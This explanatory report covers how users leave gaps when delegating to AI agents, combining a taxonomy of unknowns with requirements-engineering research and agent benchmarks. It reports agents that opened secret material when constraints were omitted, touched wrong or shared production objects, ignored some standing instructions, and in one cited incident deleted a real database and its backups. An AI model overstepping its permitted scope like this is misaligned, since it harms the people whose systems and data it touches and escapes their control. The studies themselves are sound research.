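# Unknown unknowns in delegating tasks to AI agents: finding the context a model lacks, and the evidence for the methods

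## The four kinds of knowledge a user brings to a task

Instructions for a job are never complete, because whoever writes them leaves out things they have not decided yet, things that seem too obvious to mention, and things they have never thought of. A human colleague fills many of these gaps from shared experience or by asking questions. People who delegate work to AI systems leave the same gaps, but an AI system draws on an enormous amount of text and usually has no information about them in particular. In July 2026 Thariq Shihipar, who works on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, sorted the gaps into known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns, a vocabulary most people associate with an American defence secretary. He also described techniques for finding the gaps.

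An *agent* here is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It might search the web, edit a file or run a command, then choose the next step based on the result. The *harness* is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs the tools and passes its questions to the user. In the conference talk *Field Guide to Fable*, Shihipar (2026) used a Pokémon puzzle to show what a harness adds. A normal chat model can produce the thousand or so Pokémon names but fails when someone asks which ones end in "aw". The same kind of model inside Claude Code finds Croconaw and Drednaw because it can download the list and write a short script to filter it.

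The *request* is whatever the user tells the agent to do, including attached files and standing instructions. *Context* is all the information the model has when it decides what to do next, including the request, anything the harness has added, and anything the agent has found. A request is *underspecified* if, even with the rest of the available context, it does not establish what the user wants done. This has little to do with length. "Fix the failing test" may be clear in a project with one failing test and an obvious cause, and a ten-page specification can still leave open what its writer cares about most.

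### The map, the territory and the guess

Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), which Shihipar wrote for users of that model, starts by distinguishing a map from the territory it depicts. The map is the prompt, context and any reusable instructions the user gives the agent. The territory is where the work has to happen, which for a programmer means the codebase and for everybody means the real world and its constraints. Unknowns are the difference between the two. In the talk, Shihipar described an unknown as a decision point that the agent runs into in the territory but the user has not specified in the map. The agent then has to act on its best guess about what the user would want.

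An agent that works for hours reaches more points where it has to guess than one that answers a single question. Shihipar thinks the user's own clarity now limits the quality of the work. A longer request only partly solves the problem. According to the Anthropic guide, an agent given instructions that are too specific follows them even when changing course would be better, and one given instructions that are too vague falls back on industry practice that may not suit the task. A user who has not thought about their unknowns risks both failures, since they cannot tell where the agent should follow the plan and where it should depart from it.

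Most of the agent's guesses are harmless. An agent writing a program chooses hundreds of variable names without asking, and few users mind. A guess matters when the plausible answers lead to different results and the user cares which result they get.

Gaps in the instructions all look much the same to the agent. The four categories sort them by whether the user has the missing information and whether the user is aware of having or lacking it. This is useful because the user has to act, and what they can do about a gap depends on which category it falls into.

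### The four categories

In one example, a parent asks an agent to plan four days in Lisbon for a British family of five. In another, a developer at a small company asks an agent for a button that exports this year's invoices as a spreadsheet for the accounts team.

A *known known* is something the user knows and has stated in the request. The parent gives the dates and the budget, and the developer lists the columns. Shihipar more or less equates this category with the contents of the prompt, so a fact the user knows but has not written down belongs in another category.

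A *known unknown* is a question the user knows about but has not yet answered. The parent cannot decide whether to hire a car. The developer is waiting to hear from the finance director whether cancelled invoices belong in the file. The user can list these questions without a special technique. But if the request doesn't mention them, the agent will answer them itself, and the user may not notice.

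An *unknown known* is something the user takes for granted or would recognise on sight but would not write down. The grandmother in the Lisbon party cannot manage stairs, and her family knows this so well that no one would think to tell a travel agent until they arrived at a hotel without a lift. In the developer's case, the company's financial year begins in April. Everyone at the company understands "this year's invoices" on that basis, but an agent that assumes the year begins in January would misinterpret the phrase.

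An *unknown unknown* is a relevant matter the user has not considered. The parent does not know that Portugal, like the rest of the Schengen area, requires a British visitor's passport to stay valid for three months after the visit. The developer joined the company last autumn and does not know that colleagues once built the same export and withdrew it because it showed one client's invoices to another. Both examples are hazards, but unknown unknowns can also be opportunities. One of the questions the Anthropic guide uses to define the category is whether the user knows how good something can be. The accounting program might be able to read invoices straight from the database, which would make the spreadsheet unnecessary.

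A fact's category depends on the person and the moment. The passport rule is routine to a travel agent. For the parent, it becomes a known unknown once somebody mentions it (do all five passports comply?) and a known known once the parent has checked them. Shihipar says that the best users of coding agents have relatively few unknowns, because they know in detail what they want and know both the code and the model well, but that they still assume they have some.

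### Facts left unsaid, and tastes that resist saying

The definition of the unknown known covers two different kinds of knowledge. One is so obvious to the user that they would never write it down, and the other is something they would recognize on seeing it. The grandmother's trouble with stairs is the first kind, because the parent would state it in a few words if asked. The family's taste in hotels is the second. If asked about it, the parent would say something like "comfortable, with a bit of character", which describes many hotels in Lisbon, but they could pick one from photographs of four hotels in seconds.

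So an agent should ask the user about unstated facts, but show them examples to find out their tastes. The guide's practical examples of unknown knowns are nearly all tastes. In visual design, for example, Shihipar finds it hard to articulate what he wants but knows it when he sees it, so he has the agent produce several versions for him to react to.

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that finds out what customers need, has worked with both halves for years. *Unknown knowns* (2011), the outline of a conference panel, lists four ways a customer may fail to share relevant knowledge with an analyst. The customer may withhold it deliberately to gain an advantage, leave it out by accident because they do not see its value, try to share it but fail to put it into words, or not realise they have it. The stairs example is the second kind, and the hotel example is the third.

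Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, give an example of a fact that one question brought out. They staged 34 interviews in which people proposed software to an analyst. One customer, an art historian, wanted a system to help attribute paintings to artists. He knew that many of the pictures he needed were on paper in photo libraries, but he did not think this was relevant. The analyst, who had assumed the pictures were digital files, asked whether they were in .jpg or .tiff format. The customer asked if that was important and replied that there was no digital archive. He could easily have explained this earlier, but he had seen no reason to.

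The same paper uses a set of predicates, taken over from earlier work by Vincenzo Gervasi and others, that make the contrast exact. Let *k* be a piece of information. It is *relevant* if it matters to the project, *accessible* to a person who can draw on it in reasoning or acting, *expressible* if that person can put it into words, and *articulated* if they have done so. Applied to the user, the two kinds of unknown known come out like this:

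- unstated fact: relevant(*k*) ∧ accessible(*k*) ∧ expressible(*k*) ∧ ¬articulated(*k*)
- taste: relevant(*k*) ∧ accessible(*k*) ∧ ¬expressible(*k*)

A question asks the user to articulate *k*. The user can do this when *k* is an unstated fact, but not when it is a taste, however good the question is, because a taste is not expressible. A set of options lets the user apply *k* without describing it, since "that one" is an adequate answer. Ferrari and colleagues do not fully separate the two cases. In words, they define the unknown known as something the customer can in principle express, but in their formula for tacit knowledge, the customer cannot express it properly in what they are saying and says something related instead.

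Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, is usually credited with the idea that some knowledge is hard to put into words. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how. Polanyi's examples in the earlier *Personal Knowledge* include riding a bicycle and finding one's own raincoat among twenty others. He also argues there that no diagram can fully convey a surgeon's understanding of how the organs lie inside the body. Even with a complete set of cross sections showing the position of every organ, he says, a student would have to put them together by an act of insight that no rule guides.

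One objection to the argument about the surgeon is that if the cross sections, with their order and spacing, fix the arrangement, they also state it. Polanyi's answer is that applying any symbol to the world takes skill in recognizing a thing as an instance of a word, and he thinks nobody can write that skill out in full. He doesn't have to be right about all language for the point to matter in delegation. It is enough that users know some things they can't put into words today with reasonable effort, as the raincoat example shows. What they can put into words also changes. People who have looked at four designs can often say something about what they dislike in three of them, and Shihipar counts putting such preferences into words early as one of the main benefits of a prototype.

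### Where the categories come from

The four-way division goes back to the Johari window, a square with four panes that the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harry Ingham drew in 1955 at a summer laboratory on group behaviour and named after themselves. Bergquist's *The New Johari Window #2* describes the panes in terms of a person's behaviour, feelings and motives. The open pane holds what both the person and the people around them know, the blind pane what only others know, the hidden pane what only the person knows, and the unknown pane what neither side knows.

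Kerwin (1993), in *None too solid*, an article about ignorance in medicine, lists known unknowns, unknown unknowns and "tacit knowing" (things we do not know we know), in wording close to the modern terms. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the terms famous at a press conference on 12 February 2002. According to Skepticblog's *The Unknown Unknowns* (2012), he spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and "the ones we don't know we don't know". He left out unknown knowns, which requirements engineers took up in *Unknown knowns* (2011) after noting that his three categories fitted their subject surprisingly well. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, then used all four categories to review the field's methods.

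The meanings of these terms have shifted over this history. Rumsfeld's categories describe what one party knows and how aware it is of that. The Johari window and the definitions in requirements engineering describe two parties. For Ferrari and colleagues, a known unknown is something the customer has not said but the analyst knows or suspects the customer could say. In their example, a public administrator wants a platform for monitoring EU-funded projects, and the analyst is sure the administrator knows how the monitoring currently works and will ask about it. In Shihipar's scheme, a known unknown is an open question in the user's own mind. The administrator knows the procedure but has not mentioned it, so under that scheme it is an unknown known. Anyone applying results from requirements engineering to Shihipar's scheme therefore has to translate the terms.

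The difference is greater still for unknown unknowns. In requirements engineering, the term means that neither the customer nor the analyst has the information, whereas Shihipar means only that the user lacks it. The agent may already have it or be able to look it up, and his suggestion that users ask an agent for their unknown unknowns depends on this. In the Johari window, his category covers both the unknown pane and the blind pane, which contains the passport rule.

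Ferrari and colleagues give a rough indication of how often each kind turns up. Their analyst marked 232 fragments of speech as ambiguous, and the researchers then judged what clarifying each one had revealed. In interviews with software engineers, 75 per cent of the cases revealed something the customer had known but not conveyed, and 16 per cent revealed something neither side had known. With experts from other fields, the figures were 84 and 12 per cent. The same analyst conducted every interview and the researchers did the classifying themselves, and they ask readers not to generalise from the numbers. The method is also biased, because it can count a gap only if someone said something related to it, and a matter nobody has considered seems less likely to come up that way than one the customer knows well.

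Kerwin's list also includes error, the things we think we know but do not, which Shihipar's scheme could use. Suppose the developer writes in the request that the database holds one row for each invoice, when it holds one for each payment. Because the statement is in the prompt, it passes for a known known, and an agent that trusts it will produce wrong totals without reaching a gap in its instructions. Shihipar defines an unknown as something in the territory that is missing from the map, so the definition does not cover false entries on the map. Machine-learning researchers also use "unknown unknowns" in a sense close to Kerwin's error, for cases where a model is confident and wrong.

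### Who holds the missing information

The categories describe a user's awareness of a gap, but not where to find the missing information, which is often more useful for choosing a technique. The passport rule and the April financial year are both missing from their requests, but a search can find the rule on a government website, while the financial year is in the developer's head and has to be asked for.

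*Where the missing information is, and what reaches it (this report's own analysis)*

| Who or what holds it | Examples | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The user, who could state it | The grandmother cannot manage stairs; the financial year starts in April | An interview, in which the agent questions the user before starting |
| The user, who can only recognise it | Which hotel feels right; how the export page should look | Several options or a prototype to react to, or an existing example to point at |
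| Files or the web | The withdrawn export in the project's history; the passport rule | A blind spot pass, in which the agent studies the area and reports what the user has failed to consider |
| The model's general knowledge | Spreadsheet programs tend to strip the leading zeros from invoice numbers | A blind spot pass, or a short lesson on the subject |
| Nobody, until the work is under way | The export takes ten minutes for the one client with 200,000 invoices | Implementation notes, in which the agent records its decisions and departures from the plan |

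Known unknowns can fall in any row. The parent undecided about the car may need a fact from the web (what parking costs in Lisbon) or may just need to decide. Because they are aware of the question, they can at least look for the answer in the right place.

The rows of the table are not fully separate. If the developer writes the April rule into the agent's standing instructions, it moves from their head into a file, and no agent has to ask about it again. The model's general knowledge is a poor substitute for the web when facts change, as border rules do. Shihipar says that the model knows more than he does about almost everything and that he only has to get it out. This is one experienced user's impression, and it is more plausible for general know-how than for a particular company's invoice history, which the model can know only if someone has put it in the context.

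Shihipar's account of editing a launch video shows what happens when a user misjudges which kind of knowledge they have. The picture looked muted, and he knew that the remedy was called colour grading. He asked the agent for a few variations, as one would for a matter of taste, but could not choose between them because he did not know what good colour grading looked like. So he asked the agent to teach him about it instead.

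Sutcliffe and Sawyer had drawn up a comparable table thirteen years earlier, with techniques for human analysts down the side and kinds of unknown across the top. They recommend open-ended questions for unknown knowns, which agrees with the analysis here as far as unstated facts go. They rate prototypes as good for known unknowns, where one can build and compare design variations, but of "limited potential" for unknown knowns, which is where Shihipar uses them. Both views are expert judgements, and neither comes with an experiment. The conflict is probably smaller than it seems, because Shihipar is mostly thinking of how things look, while the requirements literature contains many unknown knowns like the paper photo libraries, which no mock-up of a screen would have revealed. It may also matter that an agent can now produce four mock-ups in one sitting, which an analyst in 2013 could not.

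The slides offer no "silver bullet" for unknown unknowns, and the accompanying paper, *Requirements elicitation* (2013), calls them the most difficult question in the field. Asking who holds the answer removes part of the difficulty. In one of the interviews by Ferrari and colleagues, the customer wanted a smart elevator, and neither he nor the analyst thought of safety certification, although the information was in regulations that anyone could have looked up. An agent with a search tool and an instruction to look for such things has a fair chance of finding them.

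In another of their cases, a harder one, a physician wanted software to help general practitioners diagnose skin conditions. He agreed with the analyst that the aim was to cut unnecessary referrals to dermatologists. Later he mentioned patients whose doctors had prescribed an antihistamine when they needed an antibiotic, and the analyst pointed out that this did not fit the agreed aim. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician said the main objective was for the doctor to recognise when a condition could be severe, not to reduce the number of referrals. No file contained that goal, and he had already given a different answer when asked about his goals. He arrived at it only when an example from his own practice conflicted with the agreed aim.

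## Writing the request: what to state first, and what gaps cost

The physician who revised the aim of his diagnostic software halfway through an interview could not have written a complete request at the start. Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the instructions people give an AI system with a contract between someone who wants a job done and the person they hire. A "complete contingent contract" would fix what the hired person receives for every action in every possible state of the world, but in practice nobody can write one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves unstated that the buyer does not mean to pay for rotten peas, and that neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop.

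Their paper concerns reward functions, the numerical scores that developers use to train AI systems, but most of the reasons it gives for why these are incomplete also apply to written requests. People fail to imagine a circumstance, which is how an unknown unknown arises. They decide that spelling out every term would take more effort than it saves, so they leave out facts they could have stated. They cannot describe some preferences unambiguously, such as a taste in hotels. They also leave matters open on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then. For this reason, an incomplete request is sensible for the parent who has not decided about the hire car.

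Incomplete contracts still work because law and custom fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot whose reward depends only on the boxes it carries across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person on the same terms walks round the vase, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because the contract also has implied terms. The employer may charge for the breakage, other employers may hear about it, and most people would feel bad. They argue that nobody could simply write all such norms into the robot, because the norms depend so much on the situation. For example, the vase wouldn't matter if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, unless the patients regarded it as sacred.

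A language model is better placed than the robot of 2018 because its training text contains a lot about vases and their owners, so a user can leave many general norms unstated. The remaining gaps are mostly local, such as the grandmother's trouble with stairs.

Anthropic wants its models to supply implied terms. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models and which it uses in training them, distinguishes a user's immediate desires (the specific outcomes they ask for) from their final goals (their deeper reasons for asking). The company also wants models to attend to standards the user has not stated. For the developer in the earlier example, the immediate desire is an export button, the final goal is accounts that balance, and an unstated standard might be that new code uses the same programming language as the old. If the user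 writes down the final goal, the model doesn't have to guess it. The constitution shows what the company is aiming for, but it offers little evidence of how often a model guesses the final goal correctly.

### Purpose, limits and freedom

A user who writes more can still be too specific or too vague, a dilemma described in Anthropic's field guide. Suppose the developer writes, "Use the report module to export this year's invoices as a spreadsheet with these nine columns," but the report module silently stops at 10,000 rows. An agent that takes the request literally delivers an incomplete file. If the developer instead writes, "Give accounts an invoice export," the agent may build what accounting programs usually offer, perhaps a PDF for each calendar month, which is no use to this team.

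A sentence of medium length would not solve this. The trouble with the first version is that a reader cannot tell which parts the developer would give up. The nine columns may be essential, while the report module was just the first thing that came to mind. It helps to write down three matters separately: the purpose, meaning what the result is for; the limits, meaning what the agent may not do on the way; and the freedom, meaning what the agent may decide for itself, including which parts of the user's own plan it may drop. The developer's request might then read:

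> Accounts need every invoice from this financial year (April to March) in one spreadsheet so they can check the total against the bank statement. Read from the invoice database but change nothing in it, and do not send the file to anyone. I would start with the report module, but use something else if it gets in the way. The layout is up to you. I have not decided whether to include cancelled invoices, so make them easy to add or remove.

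When the report module stops at 10,000 rows, the agent now has reason to abandon it, but not to start repairing the database. The check against the bank statement needs every invoice, and the developer offered the module only as a starting point.

Contract theory has rough counterparts to two parts of this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report that when a contract cannot cover everything, somebody must have the authority to decide the cases it omits, and the parties do best when that authority goes to the one whose decisions in those cases most affect the outcome. Saying what the agent is free to decide allocates that authority. In the extreme case, the owner sells the firm to the hired person, who then cares about the whole result and not just the part the contract measures. Stating the purpose is only partly similar, because it gives an agent information without changing its incentives.

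Limits sometimes need their reasons too. As with the vase and the trauma patients, a rule without its purpose doesn't help an agent decide when to make an exception. "Leave the database alone" would stop an agent from fixing an obvious fault next month. Adding "until the auditors have finished copying it" would let the agent fix the fault once the copy is done.

Stating a limit does not guarantee that an agent will keep to it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined instructions in context files, the standing notes developers keep in a project for coding agents to read. Agents followed these instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they never followed. If breaking a limit would have serious consequences, withholding a password, for example, is safer than asking the agent not to use it.

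### Goals, context and constraints

In the experiments below, researchers removed one kind of information from a request and tested what happened to the same task. This is close to comparing a request in these three parts with an ordinary one, which none of these experiments did.

A request can be unclear because its wording has several possible meanings or because it leaves out a necessary detail. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) reserves the word "ambiguity" for the first, which is a property of the language itself, and calls the second "underspecification", which also depends on the context. In the paper's example of underspecification, a user tells an agent to "handle" some payment requests. The agent pays the overdue ones, though the user might have wanted it to reject them or only list them. The same word might be clear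 in an office with a standing rule about payment requests.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two forms of underspecification, ambiguity and missing information. Its 48 practical tasks, adapted from two existing benchmarks, include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and drafting a report from access logs. Each task has a full version and six underspecified versions, each with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. The goal is the intended final state and deliverable. The context is the inputs, tools and other information the agent needs to reach the goal. The constraints are the rules on what the agent may open or do, and on what needs approval.

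In the full version of one task, the agent must report the number of lines in a file as a single integer. When the goal is ambiguous, it must provide "a suitable summary" of the file. When the goal is missing, it receives only the file's path and some access rules. The researchers ran every version of every task three times with each of five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, with a 300-second limit, for a total of 20,160 runs.

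A program checked each run for completion, meaning that the agent produced the required output and took the required steps, and for compliance, meaning that it kept to the constraints. A run succeeded only if it passed both checks. The program judged every run against the full version of the task, even when the agent had seen only part of it.

*Results that Huang and colleagues report for each version of the request, averaged over 20 combinations of model and harness. The last column estimates what answers to the agents' questions would have added.*

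| Version of the request | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Runs with a question (%) | Estimated gain in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 9.6 |
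| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

When the goal was missing, 80 per cent of runs left the work unfinished but broke no constraints. Ambiguous context also lowered completion, and it was the most expensive kind of gap. Those runs used about 69 per cent more tokens (the units of text by which providers usually charge) than runs with full information, plausibly because the agents had to find and compare several candidate sources.

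When constraints were missing, the agents finished 77.5 per cent of runs, slightly more than with full information, but every finished run broke a constraint. A user would have had trouble noticing the violations. In the access-log task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote twelve byte-identical reports across the full-information and ambiguous-constraint conditions, although it had opened secret material in some of those runs.

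The zero in the bottom row is better read as the result of both omitting a limit and pointing the agent towards the forbidden thing. Huang and colleagues print the requests and tool descriptions in full for a meeting-scheduling task. The complete version forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the description of the packet tool warns that it exposes credentials and is not needed. The version with constraints missing drops the ban, describes the same tool neutrally as the way to get the complete validation packet for the task, and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that looks useful. An agent that opens the packet is doing what the request suggests, and a new employee would very likely do the same. The general instructions for constructing the tasks allow this kind of nudge, so the example is probably not unusual.

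Even so, the row above it suggests that an imperfect limit is worth writing. When the material clearly contained secrets, compliance was 46.6 per cent with a loosely worded ban in the request, compared with 4.7 per cent without it.

The models that did best on complete requests did not do best on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often with full information, but came fourth and fifth of the five models on the average of the six incomplete versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro was last with full information and first when the goal was missing. Results also varied between runs. With an ambiguous goal, at least one of three attempts succeeded in 39.7 per cent of cases, but all three succeeded in only 10.8 per cent. A vague request that succeeds once may therefore fail when repeated with the same model and harness.

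The experiment can show the harm of saying too little, but not the harm of prescribing a bad route. In the full version the instructions were always right, so no agent needed to depart from them, and the completion check required particular steps. One run by GPT-5.6 Sol passed the checks on its output and its submission but failed the task because the agent had skipped a call that lists the available tools and had opened a preview it was not supposed to use.

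### How much a question could recover

The agents in these runs could ask questions, but nobody answered them. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated what an answer would have been worth. For each run, let *C* be 1 if the agent asked the user for information or permission and 0 if it did not, and let *J* be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let *F* be the share of successes when the same model and harness did the same task with full information. The estimate assumes that an answer would have turned the run into one with full information, so it replaces *J* with *F* wherever the agent asked:

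J_clar = (1 − C)J + CF

Subtracting *J* and averaging over all runs gives the estimated gain *g*:

g = E[J_clar − J] = E[C(F − J)] = P(C = 1) × E[F − J | C = 1]

A run without a question adds nothing to the gain, so the gain equals the share of runs with a question multiplied by the average improvement in those runs.

When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8 per cent of runs, and full information would have raised success in those runs by about 75 points, which gives the 24-point gain in the table. When constraints were missing, full information would have raised success by about 65 points in the runs where agents asked, but they asked in only 4.9 per cent of runs, so the gain is 3.2 points. Had they asked about constraints as often as about goals, with the same benefit each time, the gain would have been about 21 points. The difference between the two gains therefore comes almost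 entirely from how seldom agents asked when constraints were missing.

An agent with no goal has nothing to do next, so the gap is obvious, but an agent with no constraints can carry out every step of the task without any sign that a rule is missing. Vague goals fall in between. Agents asked about an ambiguous goal less than half as often as about a missing one, presumably because "a suitable summary" gives them something to work on. On the estimates, this reverses the order of the two conditions, and success would reach 36.6 per cent with the goal missing but 31.6 per cent with the goal ambiguous. A half-stated goal may therefore be worse than none if the agent can ask and the user is there to reply.

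These estimates of the gains are optimistic. They assume that one question brings back everything the request left out and that the user knows the answer, though users often don't. They also ignore what the agent did before asking, so a run can count as recovered even if the agent opened a forbidden file before requesting permission. LHAW, a benchmark that gives agents a tool for questioning the user, measures this exchange more directly.

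### Research questions with details left out

Most people give an agent some goal. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) based their study on what people actually leave out of requests to deep research agents, which search the web and academic papers over many steps and then write a long answer. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used one such agent, DR Tulu, for two weeks on questions from their own work. When an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the question and resubmitted it until they were satisfied.

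This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries, and in 176 of them the final query contained information that the first lacked. In 45 per cent of those pairs the missing information was about scope, such as a period, a place or a population. In 37 per cent it was a precise technical term, and in 33 per cent a preference about the answer, such as a format or a comparison the researcher wanted. Some first queries lacked more than one kind of information. Three people are a very small sample, and the method counts only gaps that the researchers noticed after reading a disappointing answer, so the figures leave out anything they never thought of.

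Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. A language model rewrote the questions, and two of the researchers checked the rewrites. DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools answered both versions, and another model graded every answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the original question.

On the ResearchQA benchmark, DR Tulu's average score fell from 0.79 to 0.62 when scope was missing, to 0.57 when a generic word replaced a technical term, and to 0.29 when every removable detail was gone. Across the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, removing all these details lowered the score by 26 to 65 per cent. Most real queries would be missing less, since only 21 per cent of the researchers' pairs had lacked more than one kind of information. Removing a single kind lowered scores less, and on ScholarQA-Bench,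 a set of questions about scientific literature, several of those declines were too small to distinguish from chance.

Removing preferences generally had the smallest effect, but the evidence for this is limited because only 27 of the 500 ResearchQA questions contained a preference to remove.

One question concerned tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, inhaled as a mist after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu's answer shifted to patients coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In another question, "a fungus" replaced the name of a particular species, and the answer shifted to structures found in mushrooms. Not every omission matters. An answer about methotrexate for eczema kept its perfect score when the question left out "moderate-to-severe", because the answer covered the drug's use in that group anyway. The answer to a question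 about zeolites, a family of minerals, scored higher after the rewriting made the question's terms vaguer.

Wen and colleagues measured the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them, for two of the agents on two of the benchmarks. When they removed every detail they could from the question, the share went from 50.5 to 50.9 per cent for DR Tulu and from 70.9 to 68.8 per cent for GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant. They conclude that incomplete queries do not make the agents invent more, which is reasonable for claims with a citation, but the measure does not cover claims without one. Checking a report's references will therefore not show a reader that the report answers a different question.

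The agents themselves seldom pointed out that anything was missing.

*How agents responded when every removable detail was gone from the question, in per cent of answers. The ranges cover the three benchmarks that Wen and colleagues used.*

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of recognising the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
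| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

The agents' instructions did not mention that a question might be incomplete, and DR Tulu does not support a conversation of several turns, so the user could not have answered a question from it. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers without one. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may state assumptions mainly when the question is especially unclear, so this result does not show that stating them reduces quality. A stated assumption also shows the user which detail to correct, a benefit that a quality score does not measure.

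The search records give some support to the half of Anthropic's dilemma about vagueness. When details were removed from the question, the agents took fewer of their search terms from the user's words. More of the terms did not appear in the question, in earlier searches or in anything the agents had retrieved, which suggests that the agents filled the gap with what the model had learned in training is usual for the subject. They also switched between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less.

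### Acting on the wrong thing

A research report on the wrong patients wastes an afternoon, but an agent with permission to delete things can do more harm. In 2026, an agent reportedly working on a test copy of the systems of a company, PocketOS, deleted the real database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that depended on them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of an instruction that did not enforce the scope the user intended.

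Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 kinds of software operations task, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each one on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. They wrote a fully explicit instruction for each task, then varied three things: how clearly it states the action, how precisely it identifies the object, and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread. This produced 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 instructions in all. The environment and the correct action stayed the same, and a program compared the state of the system before and after each run.

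Agents touched the wrong object or went further than the task required in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness. Across all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing or asked a question, the range was 27.0 to 46.3 per cent.

Identifying the object clearly mattered most. When the instruction named it exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of the runs where it acted. When the instruction used a phrase like "the old one", which fitted several candidates, that fell to 8.6 per cent, and in three quarters of the runs where the agent acted, it hit a wrong target. Making the intended action less clear lowered the rate less, from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. An agent can often work out what the user wants done if only one object fits the description, but when several fitted, the agents tended to pick a plausible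 one from the surroundings and go ahead.

Agents acted almost as often on shared systems, where a mistake would spread to other people, as on contained ones (64.0 and 65.5 per cent of runs). The requests lacked an implied term, since most human operators would take "production" as a reason to check first even if their instructions didn't mention checking. Agents asked more questions when it was less certain which object was meant. Ji and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the one for missing constraints, which is that an agent can ask which of four branches to delete, but danger alone doesn't give it a specific question to ask.

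The type of system an agent can access also affects how often a vague instruction leads it to exceed the required scope. On seven of the nine types of system in the benchmark, the agent did so in 14 to 38 per cent of runs. For tasks that change how live services run, such as directing traffic or setting capacity, the rates were 60 and 77 per cent, because an edit to a shared mechanism affects more than what the user named.

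These figures do not predict accident rates at a company. The agents acted without human confirmation, and a real operator would often have the background knowledge to tell which object is meant. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small, and stronger models may do better. Each task also has a single correct action, so the program may have marked down a few defensible alternatives.

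### An order of priority

The three studies' advice seems to conflict. Huang and colleagues advise users to state constraints first, then the result, then the context. Ji and colleagues say that naming the exact object takes users the least effort. Wen and colleagues put scope and precise terms ahead of preferences. All three inferred their advice from the damage that gaps in requests do, and none tested whether users who follow it get better results.

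Much of the conflict disappears once the agent's powers come into the picture. DR Tulu and its rivals could search and read, so the worst they could do was answer the wrong question. The agents in the other two experiments could open private files or delete things. It also makes sense to write first what an agent is least likely to ask about and what the finished work is least likely to reveal. For an agent that can change or disclose anything, that suggests the following order:

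1. What it may not open, change, delete or send, and which actions need approval. Agents asked about missing constraints in one run in twenty, and the output looked normal when they broke them.
2. The exact object of any change, by its full name or path. "The old database" is risky if there are two.
3. The result and its purpose, including how far to go. A diagnosis, a proposed repair and a completed repair are three different results, and "look into the login problem" could mean any of them.
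4. The scope of the question in time, place and population, the proper technical terms if the user knows them, and where the inputs are.
5. What the agent may decide for itself, and what the user has not yet decided.

If an agent only reads public sources, the first two items need almost no explanation, so the list begins with the result and the scope. Preferences about style and format can usually wait, partly because many are easier to recognise than to write down.

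Anthropic's guide also recommends telling the agent about the user's starting point, including how far their thinking has got and how well they know the problem and the code. Its author, Shihipar, considers this the most important part of the process, though the benchmarks do not measure it. "I joined last autumn and have never touched the billing code" takes a few seconds to write, and an agent can use it to judge which of the user's statements to check.

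All this writing takes effort, so the economists' point about drafting costs applies here too. For a quick task whose result is easy to inspect and discard, a rough request followed by a correction may take less time than a careful request. Wen's three researchers worked this way, and many of their first attempts lost them little more than the time spent waiting for an answer. This approach is a bad choice when the first attempt can do damage, such as deleting a database.

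## Learning what you have not considered in an unfamiliar area

The developer at the small company could follow that order of priority exactly and still rebuild the export that colleagues had to withdraw, because people cannot write down what they have never considered. In a *blind spot pass*, the agent studies the area before the work starts and reports what the user has not considered, so that the user can account for it in the real request.

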